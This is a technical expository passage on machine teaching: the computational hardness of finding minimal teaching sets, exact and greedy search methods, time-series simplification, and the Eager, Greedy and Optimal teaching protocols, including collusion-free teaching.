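Other learners also lead to hard problems. A nearest-neighbour learner gives each input the label of the nearest example it has seen. The smallest set of examples that lets it label the whole pool correctly is called a *minimum consistent subset*. If several examples are equally near an input, only one of them needs to have the right label. Hart formalised the problem in 1968 as a way of shrinking training data, because nearest-neighbour classifiers become slow when they store many examples.

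Banik and colleagues give a short proof that this problem is at least as hard as finding the smallest *dominating set*. In a network of people, a dominating set is a group such that everyone is either in it or knows somebody in it. The proof converts the dominating set problem into this one by labelling every person "no" and adding a newcomer, labelled "yes", who knows everybody. The distance between two people is the number of steps from one to the other through acquaintances.

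1. The newcomer has to be in the subset, as the only example of "yes".
2. The newcomer is one step away from everyone else.
3. Each of the others therefore needs a chosen "no" person at most one step away, or the newcomer's label would win.

The chosen "no" people form a dominating set, and any dominating set works. The logarithmic limit for set cover also holds for dominating sets, so it applies to this learner.

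Real data often have more structure than an arbitrary network, so researchers have looked for easier special cases. For points in the plane, Wilfong proved in 1991 that the problem is NP-complete with three labels. (An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard one whose proposed solutions are quick to check.) *Some results on Minimum Consistent Subsets of Trees* (2023) lists other known results for the plane. Two labels are enough for NP-hardness, but the problem can be solved in on the order of n² steps if all the points lie on a line, as the ten integers do, or if there are two labels and one belongs to a single point. The problem in the plane is also W[1]-hard in the size of the subset, so fixed-parameter tractability in that size is again unlikely.

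Trees were the next candidate, because many hard network problems become easy on them. A tree could be a taxonomy, with the distance between two items being the number of steps from one to the other. For two labels, one algorithm takes on the order of n⁴ steps. *Minimum Consistent Subset for Trees Revisited* (2023) gave an algorithm that is polynomial for any fixed number of labels c, with a bound of 2⁴ᶜn²ᶜ⁺³, so each extra label raises the exponent of n by two. Banik and colleagues then proved that the problem on trees is NP-complete if the number of labels is unlimited. They also lowered the bound to 2⁶ᶜn⁶, which makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable in the number of labels.

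For five labels and 1,000 items, this reduces the bound from about 10⁴⁵ steps to about 10²⁷, but a program that needed 10²⁷ steps would still take far too long to run. An explanation of a yes/no model needs only two labels, and the n⁴ algorithm is the better choice in that case.

The problem is also NP-complete on interval graphs, in which the items are intervals on a line and overlapping intervals are neighbours. *Minimum Strict Consistent Subset in Paths, Spiders, Combs and Trees* (2024) mentions an approximation algorithm for these graphs. It also reports that the problem is APX-hard on circle graphs, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a solution arbitrarily close to the optimum.

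### Can an extra example spoil a teaching set?

For the nearest-neighbour learner, (3, no) and (8, yes) teach the threshold rule on the ten integers. If the correct example (5, no) is added, the set no longer teaches the rule, because 6 is closer to 5 than to 8 and the learner switches its answer for 6 from yes to no. Adding (6, yes) as well restores the correct answer.

This can't happen to a learner that picks the simplest consistent hypothesis. If a set teaches the target exactly, so does every larger set of correct examples that contains it. Mathematicians call such a property *monotone*. So if a set fails, all its subsets fail too.

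The reverse form makes it useful in a search. If a program runs the learner on 500 of the 1,000 inputs and the learner doesn't reach the target, the program can discard all 2⁵⁰⁰ subsets of those 500 after that single run. The program can also test whether an input is indispensable by running the learner on all the others. If the learner doesn't reach the target, every teaching set must contain the omitted input.

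For the ten integers and the eliminating learner, ten such runs show that 5 and 6 are indispensable, and an eleventh confirms that these two are enough. Eleven runs therefore find the smallest teaching set and prove that it is the smallest, whereas testing every set of two or fewer examples would take 56. The test is less informative for the two-bit rule A, which has four smallest teaching sets. No input belongs to all four, so leaving out any single input changes nothing.

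Another method starts with the whole pool and deletes examples as long as the learner still reaches the target. With a monotone learner, the result contains no superfluous example, but it can be much larger than the smallest set. For example, the candidates might be the ten rules that each give "no" for exactly one integer, with 7 as the target's exception. The example (7, no) is enough by itself to teach the target. If the program deletes that example first, nine "yes" examples remain, and all of them are needed because each rules out a different rival.

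Trained statistical models are generally not monotone. In *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset*, Ma, Nowak and colleagues (2018) study a learner that estimates a threshold between −1 and 1 as the midpoint of the two closest examples with opposite labels. Suppose the true threshold is 0 and the pool contains −0.9, −0.5 and −0.1, labelled no, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, labelled yes. The learner infers a threshold of 0.1 from the full pool, but 0 from −0.5 and 0.5 alone. They show that, for n random examples, the error is on the order of 1/n from the full pool and 1/n² from the most symmetric pair.

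With such a learner, a subset may succeed even when the whole pool fails, so none of the shortcuts above are safe. A program can still discard sets by size: once it has found a teaching set of seven, it can ignore sets of eight or more. Ma and colleagues also prove that some learners never gain from a smaller selection. These include a learner that infers the tightest interval around the "yes" examples and one that infers the widest interval the "no" examples allow, since more examples can only bring either of them closer to the target.

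Even for the learner with a simplicity preference, the property holds only for exact teaching. Suppose an explanation of "A and B" is allowed a loss of up to 1/4. The empty set then passes, but adding (11, yes) raises the loss to 3/4, so the larger set fails. Most explanations of neural networks will have to tolerate some disagreement, and this tolerance makes the pruning unsafe.

### Rules whose teaching sets have a formula

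Sometimes no search is necessary because the teacher can work out which examples to show from the structure of the class, as with thresholds. Lee, Servedio and Wan describe a richer example, the monotone DNF formulas, in *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case*. These formulas join groups of features with "or", as in "(A and B) or (C and D)". A group is true only when all its features are on, and no feature may be negated.

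If the formula has s groups and the learner knows that there are at most s, the teacher can treat each group separately. The teacher first shows an input with only that group's features on, labelled yes, and then shows the same input with those features switched off one at a time, each labelled no. For four groups of five features, this takes 4 × 6 = 24 examples out of about a million possible inputs.

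The number of examples needed depends heavily on the learner's limit on the number of groups. If the learner allows for a fifth group, the same formula needs at least 5⁴ = 625 examples. Any input missing exactly one feature from each of the four known groups could contain a fifth group, so the teacher has to show every such input to rule one out.

Lee and colleagues prove that such cases are rare. Averaged over all formulas with at most s groups and n features, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to n times s, because almost all of these formulas use every group they are allowed. But a model worth explaining with examples is probably simpler than the most complicated rule its user can imagine, and so belongs to the difficult minority. Preferring fewer groups solves the problem, because a learner that considers five groups only after every formula with four has failed will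 stop at the target after the original 24 examples.

For learners that fit a model by minimising an error plus a penalty, the formulas come from a balance of forces. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, treat ridge regression, logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide margin. At the learner's solution, the pull of the examples must exactly cancel the pull of the penalty towards zero. For an SVM whose boundary passes through the origin, one example can contribute at most 1 to this balance, while the penalty contributes λ‖θ\*‖², where θ\* is the vector of target weights and λ is the strength of the penalty. The teacher therefore needs

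$$\lceil \lambda \|\theta^*\|^2 \rceil$$

examples, where the brackets mean rounding up. With a single weight θ\* = 3 and λ = 0.5 this is 4.5, so the teacher needs five. Five copies of the input 0.3 with the label yes are enough, and no four examples can pull the weight all the way to 3.

If only the boundary matters and not the exact weights, an SVM needs one example, or two if the boundary doesn't have to pass through the origin. A learner that considers every real-valued threshold and only eliminates those that don't fit the examples could never identify the exact threshold from finitely many examples. The SVM needs only two because it always picks one particular hypothesis out of those that fit, and the teacher knows which.

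The problem is tractable here because there is an equation for the learner's solution and the teacher may construct any input. Liu and Zhu explicitly exclude the case in which the teacher must select from a given pool. That omission is serious for explaining an image classifier, since a constructed input can look like noise. Five copies of one example may also move an SVM to the right weights, but they would teach a person no more than one copy would.

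### Integer programming

A program that must select from a pool can give each input x a variable bₓ that is 1 if x is in the set and 0 if it isn't. For a learner that eliminates a known list of rivals, the search becomes

$$\min \sum_x b_x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x:\, h(x) \neq f(x)} b_x \ge 1 \ \text{ for every rival } h.$$

Each condition requires at least one example on which a particular rival disagrees with the target. With the simplicity preference, the problem for "A and B" has four variables and six conditions. If some examples take more effort to read than others, the sum can give them more weight.

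This is an *integer linear program*, and good general-purpose solvers exist for such problems. A solver first allows the variables to take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the true minimum. It then fixes variables one at a time and abandons any branch whose bound is no better than the best set found so far. The search can still take exponential time in the worst case, but if the solver finishes, its answer is guaranteed to be optimal.

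Ma and colleagues use the same kind of variables for learners that fit a statistical model. They have explanation partly in mind, and suggest that a reduced set labelled by a black-box model could serve as representative examples of its local behaviour. Their learner minimises a convex error plus a penalty, so an equation identifies its solution, and they put this equation into the teacher's problem:

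$$\min_{b,\,\theta}\ R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i b_i \nabla \ell(\theta, z_i) + \lambda\theta = 0.$$

Here zᵢ is the i-th example in the pool, ℓ is the learner's error on it, ∇ is the derivative with respect to the weights θ, and R measures how far the learner ends up from the target. The equation is usually nonlinear, which makes the problem much harder for a solver than the covering version.

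They tested it on logistic regression with two features, running ten trials for each size of pool. The table gives the medians.

| Pool size | Learner's error, as a share of its error from the full pool | Share of pool selected | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.085% | 50% | 0.3 seconds |
| 64 | 0.13% | 69% | 3.5 seconds |
| 256 | 0.63% | 67% | 1 minute |
| 1,024 | 1.3% | 86% | 23 minutes |

The solver doesn't try all 2¹⁰²⁴ subsets, and the examples it selects teach far better than the full pool. But it selects 86% of the 1,024 examples, or about 880, which is too many to read as an explanation. The objective doesn't penalise larger sets, so nothing keeps the selection small. A limit on the sum of the variables would cap its size, but the experiments don't test whether this would make the problem slower or faster to solve.

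These subsets may not be optimal either. A larger pool should contain better subsets, yet the relative error in the table gets worse as the pool grows, so the solver may have found good subsets but missed better ones. The advantage also shrank with more features. With 32 examples and 32 features, the selected subset still left 82% of the original error. For learners whose solution has no such equation, *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* describes computing an optimal training set as especially challenging and, in general, an open problem.

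### Simplifying a single time series

Even a single example can be hard to read if it is a time series, such as the number of pedestrians on a street in each hour of a day. Telle, Ferri and Håvardstun (2024), in *Optimal Robust Simplifications for Explaining Time Series Classifications*, therefore search for the best simplified version of one series. A simplification keeps some of the points and connects them with straight lines, and the classifier must give it the same label as the original.

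A series of n points has 2ⁿ − n − 1 simplifications, since at least two points must remain. That is almost 17 million for 24 points and about 8 × 10²⁸ for 96. The best one minimises

$$\alpha \cdot \text{error} + \beta \cdot \text{segments} + \gamma \cdot \text{fragility}.$$

The error is the squared distance from the original. The fragility is the share of 10,000 slightly shifted versions of the simplification that get the opposite label from the classifier. The weights α, β and γ balance the three.

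Without fragility, the optimum takes only on the order of n³ steps. The last line segment has to start somewhere, and wherever it starts, the part before it should be the best simplification of the points up to there. Leaving aside special treatment for the two ends of the series, the lowest cost up to point j is

$$\text{OPT}(j) = \min_{i<j}\ \big[\text{OPT}(i) + \alpha \cdot \text{error}(i,j) + \beta\big].$$

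A program fills in these values from left to right, a technique called dynamic programming. It works because the error and the number of segments are sums over the segments, so a choice made early in the series doesn't affect what the later part adds to either sum.

This doesn't work for fragility, because the classifier labels the series as a whole, and we can't infer much about that label from the label of the first half. Telle and colleagues therefore search in two stages. The program first lists the q simplifications with the lowest totals for error and number of segments alone. It then measures the fragility of those that keep the original label, and picks the one with the lowest total once fragility is included.

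The result is optimal if γ is no larger than the gap in cost between the cheapest simplification on the list and the last. Fragility lies between 0 and 1, so it can change a total by at most γ, which is not enough for a simplification missing from the list to beat the cheapest one. The proof assumes that the cheapest simplification keeps the original label. If it doesn't, the gap must be measured from the cheapest one that does. The whole method takes polynomial time when a list of polynomial length produces a wide enough gap.

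That condition can fail in practice. For a series of 96 heartbeat measurements, the program listed a million simplifications and the gap was still only 0.00746, less than either value of γ they had tried (0.01 and 0.1). They estimate that over a million simplifications differ from the one with the lowest objective value only by a corner moved slightly left or right. With so many near-copies in the list, raising the weight on fragility could hardly change the result.

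On the pedestrian data the simplifications were more revealing. The researchers looked at six simplified series, three from each class, and noticed that the series in one class began with a steep fall. The rule "the count drops by more than 250 between hour 0 and hour 5" agreed with the classifier on 94.5% of the 363 series. The researchers found the rule themselves, so this is a demonstration and not a test with users. A separate greedy method selected the six series, not necessarily optimally, and only the simplification of each one came with a guarantee. *INF399 MT4XAI Master's Project* (2026) applies the method to electric vehicle charging sessions, using data from the energy company Eviny.

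*Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues, 2025) helps to show how much is gained by finding the exact optimum. It compares the optimal method, without the fragility term, with three faster ones on 28 datasets, using a neural network as the classifier. The best of the faster methods was the Ramer–Douglas–Peucker algorithm (RDP), which draws a line from the first point to the last and finds the point farthest from that line. If the point is too far from the line, RDP keeps it and repeats this on both sides.

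To preserve the classifier's label 95% of the time, the optimal method kept 22% of the points on average and RDP kept 26%. To preserve it 80% of the time, both kept 12%. On a score from 0 to 100 that combines the two measures, the optimal method got 88.3 and RDP got 87.3. For the longest series in the datasets' source archive, which has about 2,700 points, the optimal method's n³ steps come to about 20 billion and RDP's n log n steps to about 30,000. Marti-Perez and colleagues therefore recommend RDP for long series.

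On the four datasets that were easiest to simplify, the heuristic RDP matched the optimal method once and beat it three times. This can happen because the optimal method minimises distance and the number of segments, whereas the score depends on whether the classifier's label stays the same. The optimal method uses dynamic programming, which needs a cost that can be split by segment. The label can't be split this way, so the method optimises a substitute objective.

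## What happens when candidate sets are tried from the smallest up?

Integer programming needs a list of the rival hypotheses or an equation for the learner's solution. Enumeration by size is another exact method, and it needs only a learner that a program can run:

1. List the candidate sets in order of complexity δ, lowest first, with a fixed rule for ties.
2. Run the learner on each set in turn.
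3. Stop at the first set from which the learner infers the target model.

The first set that succeeds is optimal, because every set with a lower δ has already failed. This is true for any learner, including statistical learners, for which pruning is unsafe. It also holds when a small fidelity loss is allowed, as long as the search stops at the first set whose loss is within the tolerance. An unfinished search still gives a lower bound. For example, if every set of up to three examples has failed, any teaching set must contain at least four.

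Trying candidate sets from the smallest up means running the learner on every set smaller than the solution. For the two-bit rule "A and B", the search tries all eleven sets of two or fewer examples before reaching the sets of three, one of which works. With a pool of 1,000 inputs and a smallest teaching set of five examples, it has to rule out 41.6 billion smaller sets first.

The softened form, which adds a weighted loss to δ, needs a different stopping rule. The search keeps the lowest total found so far and stops when the next set's δ alone is at least that high. For "A and B" with w = 8, the empty set has a total of 2. No set with two or more examples can beat that, so the search can stop after checking the four single examples.

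### Counting symbols instead of examples

Enumeration fails if infinitely many candidate sets have the same complexity. Suppose the target is a computer program whose inputs are strings of any length. There are then infinitely many sets of one example, so a search ordered by number of examples never reaches the first pair.

Telle and colleagues therefore order the sets by total length in *The Teaching Size*. Only finitely many sets fit within any given length, so the search reaches every set eventually. The teaching size of a target f is

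$$TS(f) = \min_S\ \{\delta(S) : L(S) \text{ computes the same function as } f\},$$

where δ(S) is the length of all the inputs and outputs in S. The learner picks the shortest program that fits the examples, and the alphabetically first if several are equally short. It needs some preference of this kind, because infinitely many programs agree on any finite list of inputs and differ elsewhere.

They tested this on P3, the small universal language mentioned earlier. A P3 program works on a tape of cells that holds the input, a string of 0s and 1s, with dots on either side. It has seven instructions:

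- `<` and `>` move one cell to the left or right.
- `+` and `-` change the current symbol to the next or previous one in the cycle 0, 1, dot.
- `o` prints the current symbol, and ends the program if that symbol is a dot.
- `[` and `]` repeat the instructions between them until the current symbol is a dot.

The program `[o>]` prints a symbol and moves right until it reaches a dot, so it copies its input. The example 0 → 0 doesn't teach this program, because the shorter program `o` also prints 0. The example 01 → 01 also fails, because `o>o` gives the same output with one fewer instruction. But 010 → 010, which has six symbols, does teach the copying program.

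Some programs need more than one example. The left shift moves the first digit to the end, so 0100 becomes 1000. If the input starts with 0, a shorter program that drops the first digit and always adds a 0 at the end gives the same output, and if it starts with 1, so does a shorter program that always adds a 1 instead. The teacher therefore needs two examples, such as 0100 → 1000 and 10010 → 00101. A search ordered by the number of examples would never find this pair.

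### Programs that never stop

The learner has to run a program to check whether it fits an example, and some programs never stop. No general procedure can recognise all of them in advance. Without a time limit, the learner could run one of these programs forever and never try the next.

Telle and colleagues therefore stop each run after a number of steps that may depend on the length of the input. The learner rejects any program that has not produced the stated output by then. The limit must be high enough that, for every set of examples, at least one program produces the right outputs in time. Otherwise the learner would search forever. A program that contains the examples as a look-up table always fits them, so Telle and colleagues set the limit high enough for a fast program of this kind to finish.

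They prove that, for any time limit, the search eventually finds a teaching set for every function that some program computes within that limit on all inputs. Only finitely many programs come before the target in the learner's order. Each one that computes a different function gives a different answer on some input, or fails to answer in time. Choosing one such input for each of these programs gives a finite set that rules them all out, so the search will reach either that set or a smaller one that works.

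A function that takes more steps than the limit may have no teaching set. The limit in their main experiment was 2,000 steps, and they believe only programs that never stop reached it.

### One search for many targets

In a search for one target program, the learner usually returns some other program when it is run on a set. Telle and colleagues keep these results in a "teaching book". They try the sets from smallest to largest, and whenever the learner returns a program that isn't in the book yet, they add it together with the set. The set entered for each program is therefore its smallest, so a single search solves the problem for many targets.

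Their main experiment stopped at sets of seven symbols. There were 111,569 sets up to that size, and 17,252 remained after they removed those with contradictions, repeated pairs or only empty outputs. The learner found a program for each remaining set, giving 5,062 distinct programs.

| Symbols in the teaching set | Programs entered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 26 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 331 |
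| 6 | 1,143 |
| 7 | 3,446 |

Each extra symbol roughly triples or quadruples the number of new programs. The computation needed to run the learner also grows quickly, since each extra instruction multiplies the number of possible programs by seven. Several computers can share the work, because the sets are independent of one another, and so are the programs. But the search stopped at seven symbols, and the pair of examples for the left shift has 18.

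A second experiment allowed only one example per set and went up to nine symbols. It produced 3,227 programs, and many of them hard-coded the output. If the input is short and the output is long, the shortest program often just prints that output.

The two books shared 543 programs, and 43 of these had a smaller teaching set in the first book. For instance, the program `-[o>]+o` needs nine symbols if the teacher must use a single example (1001 → 00010), but only four with two examples (an empty input that gives 10, and an input 0 that gives 0). Minimising the number of examples can therefore increase the number of symbols the reader has to read.

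Some programs can be taught with a single example, but there is no limit to how long that example may have to be. Any finite list of programs, run on the empty input, produces finitely many outputs, so some string x is not among them, and the example "empty input → x" leads the learner to a program outside the list. Infinitely many programs therefore have a teaching dimension of 1. Only finitely many example sets have fewer than, say, a thousand symbols, so some of these programs need an example at least that long.

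The learner in these experiments shared the teacher's exact order of preference. Researchers have since given P3 teaching sets to language models, which may not share that order. Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo (2021) study the related problem of teaching several programs in sequence.

### Eager, Greedy and Optimal

Many sets are left out of the teaching book because the simplest program that fits them already has an entry, even if they also fit other programs that have no entry yet. Ferri and colleagues call this procedure the Eager protocol and compare it with two alternatives, Greedy and Optimal.

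To see how they differ, suppose the learner knows three rules, simplest first: "odd", "multiple of 3" and "multiple of 5". The teacher may show one number from a pool of five, always labelled "yes", and a number's complexity is how many digits it has.

| Number shown | Digits | "odd" | "multiple of 3" | "multiple of 5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | fits | fits | |
| 25 | 2 | fits | | fits |
| 101 | 3 | fits | | |
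| 1002 | 4 | | fits | |
| 10000 | 5 | | | fits |

**Eager** gives each number to the simplest rule that fits, and skips the number if that rule already has one. So 3 goes to "odd". The simplest rule that fits 25 and 101 is also "odd", so Eager skips both. Then 1002 goes to "multiple of 3", and the largest example, 10000, goes to "multiple of 5".

**Greedy** gives each number to the simplest fitting rule that doesn't have one yet. Again 3 goes to "odd". Since "odd" now has a number, 25 goes to "multiple of 5". Only "odd" fits 101, so Greedy drops 101, and 1002 goes to "multiple of 3". The largest example has four digits. Greedy relies on the learner to reason that if the rule were "odd", the teacher would have shown 3, so 25 must stand for another rule.

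**Optimal** allows any assignment that gives each rule a different number that fits it, and picks one whose largest number has the fewest digits. Here 3 goes to "multiple of 3", 25 to "multiple of 5" and 101 to "odd", so three digits are enough.

The Greedy protocol is different from greedy selection, which builds a single teaching set one example at a time.

Ferri and colleagues prove that Greedy gives the same assignment if it goes through the rules instead of the sets. In the example, "odd" gets 3, the smallest number that fits it. Since 3 is then taken, "multiple of 3" gets 1002, and "multiple of 5" gets 25. The assignments always match because both procedures pair the smallest set with the simplest rule that fits it. When Greedy goes through the sets, it makes this pair first. When it goes through the rules, none of the earlier rules fits that set, so the set is still free when this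 rule's turn comes. Once this pair is removed, the same argument applies to the next set, and so on.

They also show that Greedy never uses a larger set than Eager for a rule that both teach. When Greedy reaches the set that Eager would use for a rule, that rule is the simplest one that fits the set. Greedy therefore assigns the set to the rule, unless it has already assigned the rule an earlier set.

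Greedy can be arbitrarily worse than Optimal. Suppose we replace 1002 in the example with an even multiple of 3 that has a hundred digits and isn't a multiple of 5. Greedy still gives 3 to "odd", so "multiple of 3" gets the hundred-digit number, which Optimal never needs.

The protocols also require different amounts of work to explain one model. With Eager, a program can search for the target alone and stop when the learner returns it. With Greedy, the target's set depends on which sets are already assigned to other rules, so the program has to work out those assignments too.

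Optimal needs the complete table of which sets fit which rules. The program can then test whether each rule can be assigned a different set within a given size limit, and find the lowest limit that works by binary search. This takes time polynomial in the size of the table. Finding the smallest teaching set for an eliminating learner is NP-hard, but Optimal solves a different problem, because its sets don't have to eliminate any other rules.

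### Three examples for any of 256 functions

Ferri and colleagues compared the protocols on all the Boolean functions of three variables. There are eight possible inputs and therefore 2⁸ = 256 functions. The size of a set was four times the number of examples plus the number of 1s in the inputs, and a set could have between one and five examples. That allows 3,488 sets. (The text of their 2024 preprint says 3,448, but its table has the correct number.)

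| Protocol | Functions taught | Size of the largest set used |
|---|---|---|
| Eager | 219 | 30 |
| Greedy | 256 | 16 |
| Optimal | 256 | 16 |

Eager could not teach the other 37 functions with five or fewer examples. Greedy taught every function with three or fewer, since a set of four examples has a size of at least 19. For 206 of the 219 functions that both protocols taught, Greedy used a smaller set.

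Greedy's largest set could not have been smaller, because the 256 functions need 256 different sets and only 232 sets have a size of 15 or less.

### Many ways to write the same rule

In that experiment, each function had exactly one formula. Most languages have many formulas for the same function, and the protocols assign sets to formulas instead of functions.

Ferri and colleagues tested this with formulas of up to three groups joined by "or". Each group joins one to three variables by "and", and any variable may be negated. These 2,952 formulas express 246 functions. They then counted reorderings of the variables within a group as different formulas, such as "b and not-c" and "not-c and b". In a further version, every formula appeared twice in a row.

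| Version | Formulas | Functions taught by Eager | by Greedy | by Optimal | Functions for which Greedy's set was smaller than Eager's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2,952 | 170 | 246 | 246 | 97% |
| With reordering | 79,158 | 170 | 189 | 246 | 88% |
| With reordering and duplicates | 158,316 | 170 | 178 | 246 | 81% |

The last column includes only the functions that both protocols taught. The second and third versions have more formulas than sets, so Optimal first covers as many functions as possible, then as many formulas as possible.

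Eager's result stays the same because it teaches only the first formula for each function. Greedy gets worse because it uses up sets on equivalent formulas. In the third version, Greedy assigned all 3,488 sets, but they taught only 178 different functions.

The number of equivalent formulas matters less than where they come in the order. To measure this, Ferri and colleagues look at the first formula that fits the smallest set, the first two that fit the second smallest, and so on. They average the number of different functions they find and call the result the redundancy spread. It is low when equivalent formulas are close together.

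With the reordered formulas and sets of up to five examples, the spread was 11.4, and Greedy's set was smaller for 88% of the shared functions. With the same formulas but sets of exactly five examples, the spread fell to 7.0, and Greedy's set was smaller for 30% of the shared functions. They also prove that, for any class of rules, adding enough copies directly after the originals makes Greedy use the same sets as Eager for every rule that both teach.

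P3 appears to have the same problem. With sets of up to six bits, Eager taught 2,032 programs and Greedy taught 6,548, one for every set. (The 2019 teaching book has only 1,616 programs up to that size, so some setting must have changed between the experiments.) Many of Greedy's programs may compute the same function, so its higher total may overstate the improvement. Greedy found a smaller set for only 6.55% of the programs that Eager also taught.

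A smaller P3 experiment used 1,267 programs and 260 sets of up to four bits. Programs that fitted exactly the same sets were treated as equivalent, which gave 106 groups with distinct behaviours. Eager taught 53 programs, each from a different group. Greedy taught 225 programs from 65 groups, and Optimal taught programs from all 106 groups. A second program with the same behaviour adds nothing to an explanation, so the relevant gain from Eager to Greedy is the increase from 53 to 65 groups.

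### How many rules force a large set?

Greedy has to use larger sets when it has already assigned all the smaller ones to other rules, which can happen only if there are enough other rules. Suppose there are eight inputs, a set's complexity is the number of examples in it, and Greedy gives some rule f a set of four examples.

1. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight inputs, and each gives a three-example set that fits f. Greedy would have used one of these if it had been free, so all 56 went to other rules. Including f, there are at least 57 rules.
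2. None of these 57 rules got a set of two examples. So every two-example set that fits at least one of them must also have gone to another rule.
3. The same reasoning then applies to sets of one example.

The number of sets in step 2 depends on what the 57 rules are. Similar rules fit many of the same sets, so they leave fewer distinct sets to count. A lower bound on the total number of rules therefore requires the smallest possible count.

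Each rule can be written as a row of 0s and 1s, with one digit for its answer to each input. Ferri and colleagues conjectured that, for k rules, the rows that represent the binary numbers from 0 to k − 1 give the minimum. In *On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching*, Sunde, Håvardstun and colleagues (2024) proved the conjecture for every number of inputs and every size of set.

For five rules and six inputs, the rows are 000000, 000001, 000010, 000011 and 000100. The first fits 15 two-example sets, one for each pair of inputs. The second adds five new sets, the third adds five, the fourth adds one and the fifth adds five, for a total of 31. The fourth row adds only one because a set is new only if it includes both of the row's 1s. In general, a row with m 1s adds

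$$\binom{n-m}{q-m}$$

new sets of q examples when there are n inputs.

Sunde and colleagues pick an input and split the rules into those that output no on it and those that output yes. The binary numbers split as evenly as possible on their last digit, into even and odd. The proof must then show that a less even split can't give a lower count. Moving rules from the smaller group to the larger one adds some sets and removes others. Using an extension of a 1970 lemma by Ronald Graham, Sunde and colleagues pair up the rows involved so that each addition is at least as large as the matching removal. When q is one less than the number of inputs, the theorem reduces to a known result about which k corners of an n-dimensional cube have the most edges between them.

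By the theorem, the 57 rules fit at least 85 two-example sets, which brings the total to 142. These in turn fit all 16 one-example sets, which brings it to 158. Greedy therefore never needs four examples when there are eight inputs and fewer than 158 rules. The figure of 158 is only a lower bound, and even with all 256 Boolean functions Greedy needed no more than three examples.

### Evidence or code?

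Three examples give the output for three of the eight inputs, so 32 of the 256 functions still fit and elimination can't identify the right one. Greedy's learner gets from 32 to one by working out which sets the teacher would have used for the other functions. One can object that the learner is decoding a message and that the examples are not evidence for its conclusion.

The extreme case is a code agreed beforehand, in which a particular input stands for each rule, whatever the input's label. Zhu and colleagues call this a coding trick or collusion.

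Goldman and Mathias proposed the best-known rule against it in the 1990s. If T(f) is the teaching set for f, the learner must still infer f when it sees any further correct examples:

$$L(T(f) \cup S) = f \quad \text{for every } S \text{ consistent with } f.$$

Eager meets this condition because a learner that picks the simplest consistent rule is monotone. Greedy doesn't, as the Boolean functions show. Take two functions that differ on a single input. If neither function's teaching set includes that input, the two sets together fit both functions. The condition would then require the learner to infer both functions from the combined sets, which is impossible, so at least one of the sets must include the input. There are 1,024 such pairs of functions, and 256 sets of three examples can cover at most 768 of them, so any protocol that meets the condition needs at least four examples for some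 function.

*Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019) avoids collusion by requiring that no two rules each fit the other's teaching set. This "no-clash" teaching needs the fewest examples of any method that satisfies Goldman and Mathias's criterion. Two formulas for the same function always clash, so no such method can teach both. Greedy can teach both only because the choice of set works as a code.

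No-clash assignments are harder to compute than Optimal ones. According to *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (2026), computing a no-clash assignment is W[1]-hard in the number of examples for certain rules defined on graphs, so it is probably not fixed-parameter tractable.

It is also unclear how many examples no-clash teaching needs in general. One conjecture is that the number never exceeds the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class contains every possible labelling. The VC dimension also determines roughly how many random examples a learner needs. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, a preprint from March 2026, claims a proof of the conjecture in its title, but *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, from October 2026, still calls it a conjecture.

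*Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) lists several other proposals for preventing coding tricks, such as requiring the method to work for any ordering of the rules or examples, or giving the teacher and learner incompatible hypothesis spaces. It also notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition of a coding trick.

Goldman and Mathias's rule may be too strict. Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2022) argue in *On Batch Teaching with Sample Complexity Bounded by VCD* that extra correct information can reasonably change a learner's mind. In their example, a student who proves a theorem without using one of the teacher's premises may start to doubt the proof, because they expect everything the teacher says to matter. The rule also excludes some probabilistic learners that reason from evidence, such as a MAP-learner that switches hypotheses when it sees more examples.

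They propose three weaker conditions instead:

- Adding rules to a class should never make it easier to teach.
- Removing inputs should never make it easier either, provided that the remaining inputs can still tell all the rules apart.
- No rule's teaching set may be contained in another rule's.

But methods that meet these conditions can still be demanding for a person. Mansouri and colleagues describe a class of sixteen rules in eight pairs. Each pair has its own input, for which one rule in the pair outputs yes and the other fifteen rules output no. A rule's outputs on three further inputs identify which pair it belongs to.

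To teach the rule that answers yes, the teacher only has to show that input. An eliminating learner needs four examples to learn the rule's partner, one to show that it answers no and three to identify the pair. No-clash teaching needs at most two examples for any rule in the class. A learner that expects only important examples can infer the partner from the "no" example alone, because that example appears in no other rule's smallest teaching set. But fifteen of the sixteen rules fit that example, so a person who doesn't know the convention would learn almost nothing from it.

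The main problem with using Greedy or Optimal to explain a model is how much they assume about the person. Eager assumes only that the person and the teacher find the same rules simple. Greedy also assumes that the person ranks the possible sets of examples as the teacher does and can work out which rule each set would be assigned to. Optimal requires the person to know the whole assignment.

Suppose Greedy uses 25, labelled yes, to teach "multiple of 5". A person who doesn't know the protocol and chooses the simplest rule that fits will conclude "odd", which agrees with the target on only half of all integers. In *XAI with Machine Teaching When Humans Are (Not) Informed About the Irrelevant Features*, Håvardstun et al. (2023) rely on a preference for simple rules when they choose examples for people, an approach closer to Eager.

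A designer could tell the person how the program chose the examples, and the person could then easily reject "odd" in this case, because 3 would have been enough. But with 256 functions and 3,488 sets, nobody could do this in their head. Goldman and Mathias's rule also suggests adding a few more correct examples and running the learner again before showing a set to anyone. If the learner's answer changes, the explanation depends partly on which examples the teacher left out.

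## When does adding one example at a time come close to the optimum?

Greedy selection avoids the cost of trying every candidate set by building a single one, one example at a time, and never reconsidering a choice. For a learner that eliminates hypotheses, the procedure is:

1. Start with no examples and a list of all the rivals that the teaching set has to rule out.
2. For each example in the pool, count how many rivals on the list it rules out.
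3. Add the example with the highest count, and cross the rivals it rules out off the list.
4. Stop if the list is empty. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Picking five examples from 1,000 this way takes 4,990 counts. At one millisecond each, that is five seconds instead of 261 years. But the resulting set may be larger than necessary.

### Three examples where two are enough

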